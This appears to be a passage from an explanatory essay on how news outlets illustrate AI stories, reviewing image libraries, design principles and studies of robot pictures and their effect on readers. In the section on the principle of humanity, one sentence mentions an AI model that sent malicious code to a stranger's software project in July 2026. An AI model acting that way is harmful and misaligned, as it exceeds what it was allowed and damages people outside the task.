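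The UKRI record lists DeepMind's project among the changes that followed the Cambridge guide. But the guide came out in January 2023, and Google DeepMind (2022) had already put at least one of the pictures on Unsplash in June 2022. The library had opened six months before the picture was posted, so it could still have influenced the project.

Both projects avoid robots, but the people behind them have different interests. West and Pearl believe that AI "can transform our world for the better", and It's Nice That's *What does AI look like?*, a feature on the fourth round of commissions, lists medical breakthroughs and sustainable energy as subjects. We and AI's volunteers are more likely to want a picture of the people who label data. DeepMind has a commercial reason to prefer cheerful pictures, and readers who see one on a news story usually won't know that an AI company paid for it.

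### What better pictures can't do

The DeepMind picture from June 2022 is titled "a group of colorful objects" and, according to its caption, represents the ways AI can solve important problems. Nobody could guess this from the title, and news sites would normally show the picture without the caption. Abstract art of this type doesn't mislead readers about AI because it conveys hardly anything about it. *Braided Networks 1* is much less vague, but a reader who doesn't know what a neural network diagram looks like could reasonably mistake the subject of the article for hair.

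More specific pictures would help, but a library would need a great many of them. Mustaklem admires Better Images of AI, but when she took on a healthcare client, none of its pictures suited the work. She said the problem was bigger than the organisation could solve. She suggests that writers give the picture desk a few keywords about the type of AI in the story, which costs nothing. In Better Images of AI's *AIHub*, a conversation on the project's blog, one participant described an institute that employs a graphic designer who can discuss the subject with the researchers, though few newsrooms can afford that for every AI story.

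Image generators don't automatically solve the problem of supply. When Adami asked ChatGPT for a picture of recent developments in AI, it produced a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens. Mustaklem says this is because the generators learned from the same science-fiction pictures that people are trying to avoid. As stock sites fill up with generated pictures, later systems may learn the clichés from those as well. But Adami's request was very general, and a more careful one can get a different result. *AI art for the Better Images of AI initiative* (2022), a blog post, offers free pictures that its author made with the generator Stable Diffusion to avoid robots and the other clichés. The author had to know what to avoid, though, and learning that is much of the difficulty for an editor.

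The four principles work well for Russell's concern about autonomous weapons, since a photograph of a Kargu drone satisfies all of them except perhaps humanity. They work less well for his hypothetical machine that gives everybody cancer in order to find a cure. No such machine exists, and Dihal and Duarte ask artists not to extrapolate "into an unlikely future", so an honest picture of it is impossible under their rules. The editor could instead rely on the necessity principle and use a photograph of a hospital ward, or of Russell. That would mislead nobody, but it wouldn't help anyone understand how a badly chosen objective leads to harm. The Terminator doesn't do that either, and perhaps no single picture can.

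The principle of humanity can also mislead. To support it, Dihal and Duarte quote a journalism professor who said that "the human is always in the loop". That is false of autonomous weapons by definition, and it is becoming less true of ordinary software as companies give AI systems longer tasks to do alone. Bryson's office cubicles would fairly illustrate a story about who builds these systems. In a story about the model that sent malicious code to a stranger's software project in July 2026, they would show who was responsible but not what happened.

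## What studies have found about AI images and their effect on readers

### People outnumber robots

Researchers use content analysis to find out how common robot pictures are. They sort the contents of every picture in a defined set of articles into categories and count how often each appears. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) uses this method on six German quality publications, including the daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the news magazine *Der Spiegel*.

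The study covered articles with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline or subtitle from 2019, which the German government had designated a science year for AI, and from the year beginning in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The search produced 589 illustrated articles with 818 pictures. Three coders recorded the main objects in each picture, so a photograph of a woman beside a robot counted as one person and one robot.

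| | 2019 | Nov 2022 to Oct 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrated articles | 125 | 464 |
| Pictures | 150 | 668 |
| Objects recorded | 219 | 1,009 |
| People (share of objects) | 44% | 45% |
| Robots (share of objects) | 16% | 7% |
| Computers (share of objects) | 9% | 13% |

In images accompanying articles about AI, people outnumbered robots by nearly three to one in 2019 and by more than six to one after ChatGPT's release. The people shown were usually those the article was about, such as scientists, managers and artists.

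These percentages understate how many pictures had a robot in them, because many pictures contained several objects. According to the study's coding manual, *Codebook on Visualizations of Artificial Intelligence in News Media Coverage* (2024), coders noted each broad type of object only once per picture. If they kept to that, about 23 per cent of pictures contained a robot in 2019 and about 10 per cent did in the later period. In both periods, about two thirds contained a person.

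The decline fits LeCun's and Russell's impressions that Terminators were becoming rarer, although LeCun meant the years before 2017. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that journalists stopped imagining AI as a robot once they had used ChatGPT as an ordinary computer program, which is plausible. The number of robots still rose, from about 35 to 67, because the six titles published more than four times as many AI pictures, so someone who read all six would have seen nearly twice as many robots as before.

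The study doesn't show how many of the robots were Terminators, because the coders had no category for science fiction or for menacing pictures. They classed 97 per cent of the later robots as "cyborgs", but the coding manual defined cyborgs broadly enough to include robotic arms and artificial limbs. The coders did have a category for weapons and war scenes, and the published percentages imply that they used it about once in each period for the objects they matched to a type of AI. A Terminator carrying a gun should have counted as both a robot and a weapon, so such pictures were probably very rare in these titles.

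### Were the robots on the right stories?

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also examined whether the pictures suited the articles. They quote Mustaklem's complaint that nobody would put a photo of a pear on an article about apples, yet stories about language models are illustrated with robots. In the German publications, robots made up only 8 per cent of the objects pictured with stories about generative AI. The researchers concluded that most robot pictures accompanied robotics topics and that there was no striking mismatch.

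Their own figures for 2022–23 don't support the statement about robotics. The papers published so many stories about generative AI that 8 per cent comes to 37 robots, about half of all the robots in the breakdown. Reinforcement learning, a training method that the researchers associate with robotics, accounts for three. When a robot did appear, it was therefore far more likely to be on a story about generative AI than on one about reinforcement learning. Mustaklem is right that the mismatch happens, but few stories about chatbots had a robot on them.

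Russell cares most about stories on danger, where the study is less helpful. The share of pictures that, together with their headlines and captions, referred to the risks of AI rose from 26 to 39 per cent between the two periods, while the share of robots fell. But Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues give no separate figure for robots on stories about risk. Under their manual, talk of "evil AI" went into a general category with visions of the future and any other article that wasn't about a particular system. Robots made up 11 per cent of the objects in that category, slightly more than on stories about generative AI.

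Krause's *Robots and Code* (2024) is closer to Russell's complaint because it examines how German quality media illustrated articles about the risks and dangers of AI between January and September 2024. Krause writes that journalists use science-fiction motifs such as robots and androids particularly when they describe the dangers of AI, and he compares this with the futuristic pictures that the press once used for nanotechnology. His case study used selected articles, so it can't give a percentage to compare with the other one. Both findings could easily be right, because robots could appear in one in ten AI pictures overall and still be a common choice for the minority of stories about catastrophe.

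### Why an image search gives a different impression

An image search for "artificial intelligence" returns far more robots than the German readers saw. Search engines find pictures that people have associated with those words, and a portrait of a company director is more likely to be labelled with the director's name. A newspaper can still use that portrait to illustrate a story about AI.

*Covering the News with (AI) Style* (Merler and dos Santos, 2020) describes how IBM researchers used software to make cover art for a special section on AI in *The New York Times*. They trained a program on pictures from a web image search to recognise what "AI" looks like, then used it to rank the pictures published with the newspaper's AI articles by how strongly they represented AI. The ranking led them to choose a human hand and a robot hand as their subject, and they trained a second program to draw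 new images of them.

In the German study, the share of pictures that tried to show AI itself fell from 37 to 23 per cent. If all the robots were in those pictures, they appeared in more than 60 per cent of them in 2019 and in more than 40 per cent later. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2019 study by Kong, who found people in 72 per cent of AI pictures in *The New York Times* and 85 per cent in *China Daily*. When the pictures did show AI, it was typically as a humanoid robot. Most AI stories in these newspapers therefore did not have a robot on them, though saying that newspapers draw AI as a robot exaggerates only a little.

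Studies of websites are harder to interpret. In *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied pictures from AITopics, an online archive of AI news. They used software to sort the pictures into ten groups by visual similarity, then interpreted the groups in terms of framing, which means presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out more than others. They identified three frames. Some pictures made AI look familiar and lifelike, some set humans and AI against each other as opposites, and some used colours and symbols to provoke an emotional reaction.

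Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report that this research found robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. They warn that its quality is hard to judge because it doesn't name all the news outlets or fully explain the automated coding. Its result may still be compatible with their own. If software puts close-up portraits, people giving talks and people outdoors into separate groups, robots can be the largest group even though people outnumber them overall.

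Another study of the same archive suggests that they do. *The gendered lens of AI* (Chen, Zhai and Sun, 2024) examined 28,199 pictures from 2010 to 2022 that contained exactly one face. The software used in the study classed 21,595 of the faces as human, and 84 per cent of those as men. It classed the other 23 per cent of all the faces as human-like, a category that includes cartoon characters as well as robots. That figure is only a rough guide to the number of robots, because the software put about one in eleven test pictures in the wrong category and might not have registered a metal skull as a face.

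These findings are weak evidence about the British and American stories that annoyed Russell. The German figures come from print editions of serious newspapers and magazines. Websites have to persuade people to click on a story, as the BBC reporter knew when he ended his article by asking about the killer robot. The researchers also left out tabloids, where they had found few illustrated articles about AI. The articles may have been different too. Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, in *A topic analysis of German media coverage of AI*, used software to analyse 4,968 German articles from 2018 to 2021 and summed up the coverage as "everything, but hardly any science fiction". An editor has less reason to put a Terminator on an article like that than on one about human extinction. Kong's figure for *The New York Times* is American, but it covers AI in general and predates the extinction warnings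 of 2023.

### An experiment with a Terminator in it

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) seems to be the closest test so far of whether the pictures change what people believe, which even an exact count of them could not show. The researchers ran an experiment in a nationally representative online survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of four texts and, independently, one of four sets of pictures, making sixteen combinations.

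One group read a text that presented AI as social progress that could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. A second read a warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity", which the researchers call the Pandora's box frame. A third read both texts and a fourth read neither. For the pictures, one group saw an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Another saw two real personal robots, chosen to look somewhat human without being unsettling. A third saw menacing images of a Terminator with the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villainous robot from an *Avengers* film. The last group saw no pictures.

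All participants then rated how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI. The researchers reversed the scores for the ban question and averaged all three into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

The pictures made no significant difference by themselves, but the texts made a small one. People who read about social progress scored 2.59 on average and people who read the warning scored 2.41, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra text, who scored 2.50.

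But the effect of the pictures depended on the text with them. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read about social progress and saw the smart speaker and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among people who read the warning and saw the Terminator and Ultron. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a picture may be ambiguous on its own, and that a text with a similar message helps people interpret it. The interaction between picture and text was small, accounting for about 1 per cent of the variation in support.

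Those two groups differed in both text and picture, so the gap of almost half a point between them can't be attributed to the Terminator alone. An editor deciding whether to put a Terminator on a frightening story needs to know what happens when only the picture changes. Bingaman and colleagues plotted the averages for all sixteen combinations, but they don't report a separate test of the warning with a Terminator against the warning with no picture. With only about 120 people in each combination, such a test would probably have missed anything but a fairly large difference.

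The definition that everyone read may also have affected the results. It ended with the statement that people sometimes describe AI as "computers being able to think for themselves". If a Terminator makes readers imagine a machine with a mind of its own, the definition had already suggested that idea to the group without pictures.

A more serious problem with using the experiment for or against Russell is that it measured support for AI, whereas his complaint is about what people understand. Someone could become better informed about AI and support it less. Participants did not have to say whether an army could build an autonomous weapon today, or whether a machine would need to be conscious to do harm.

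If the picture frightened some people, as LeCun would expect, and led others to dismiss the danger, as Russell fears, the two reactions could also cancel out in the average. The researchers did find that the effect of the pictures differed between men and women. But they checked five background characteristics in several combinations, so some such differences could have turned up by chance.

### Changing the words instead

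More recent experiments have mostly changed words rather than pictures. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested anthropomorphic language, which attributes human form, feelings or intentions to something that isn't human. They analysed responses from 815 people in the United States, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, software that suggests what to buy or watch. One version of the text about language models included a remark that nobody fully understands "how they think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind the models. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

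These questions were much closer to Russell's concerns than those in the 2021 survey. For example, participants said whether they agreed that people might one day be unable to turn off advanced AI systems. Hou and colleagues compared the two versions on thirteen measures. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no difference on twelve measures, including fears of losing control, and was inconclusive on the other. Their statistical method can support the absence of an effect, so this is stronger evidence than failing to find one.

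A further 97 people read articles that warned explicitly of catastrophe. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, which suggests that a single reading can change opinions. The questions about testing were different before and after, so they could account for part of that change. But the result for fears of losing control was inconclusive. If several pages about catastrophe didn't clearly change that belief, a single picture above an article probably wouldn't either. This is a guess, because people can take in a picture without reading anything, and a red-eyed skull is a much cruder signal than the word "think".

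In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi also indirectly tested Dihal and Duarte's claim that robots distract people from current problems. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

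The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about harms such as bias and misinformation, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was on the edge of statistical significance and did not appear in the third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi used no pictures, but if headlines about extinction don't distract people from present harms, it would be a little surprising if a picture of a robot did. Distraction could still happen in newspapers, which have limited space, and in parliaments, which have limited time, because people in a survey can worry about as many things as they like.

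One of the latest experiments changed a picture, although not on a news story. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany. In one, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had given patients better answers than doctors. Some versions described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, and others used machine-like terms, calling it precise and objective. The machine-like wording increased trust in AI.

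In the other experiment, 868 people talked to either Kai, a chatbot with a human avatar and a friendly manner, or InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and kept to the facts. Kai gave people a stronger sense that someone was there, which indirectly made their evaluations more positive. But the name and conversational style changed along with the picture, so nobody can tell how much the picture contributed. To screen out inattentive participants, Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer to every question in a block. That rule would have removed about three quarters of each sample, so they relaxed it before analysing the data.

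Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, found something similar in an experiment with 1,256 people and a system that gives financial advice. Human-like design increased people's trust, which lowered their sense of risk. If this carries over to news pictures, a friendly humanoid could make readers less worried about AI while a Terminator makes them more worried. A study that counts both as robots would miss the difference. Better Images of AI would also have a reason to object to friendly humanoids, even if they don't frighten readers.

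### Years of the same picture

All these experiments measured people's opinions after one short session, but critics of Terminator pictures are worried about readers who have seen them for years. Bingaman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only immediate effects, and suggest that future research look at repeated exposure and how long any effect lasts. Hou and colleagues similarly leave open whether human-like language has an effect that builds gradually.

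Repetition causes a further problem, because the control group has seen the pictures too. An American adult in 2020 had probably come across the Terminator many times before the survey began. By showing it to some people and not to others, the researchers measured only the effect of seeing it once more. The two groups would give the same answers if the picture were harmless, but also if earlier exposure had already convinced everybody that dangerous AI looks like a metal skeleton.

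Comparing people who read a lot of AI news with people who read very little wouldn't solve this, because the two groups differ in many other ways. It would be better to have volunteers use a news app for a year, with half of them getting a version that replaces every picture of a robot on an AI story with something else. Researchers could then ask everyone what makes AI dangerous and whether autonomous weapons already exist. This would separate the effect of a year of pictures from the effect of a single one, although most of the volunteers would still have seen the films.
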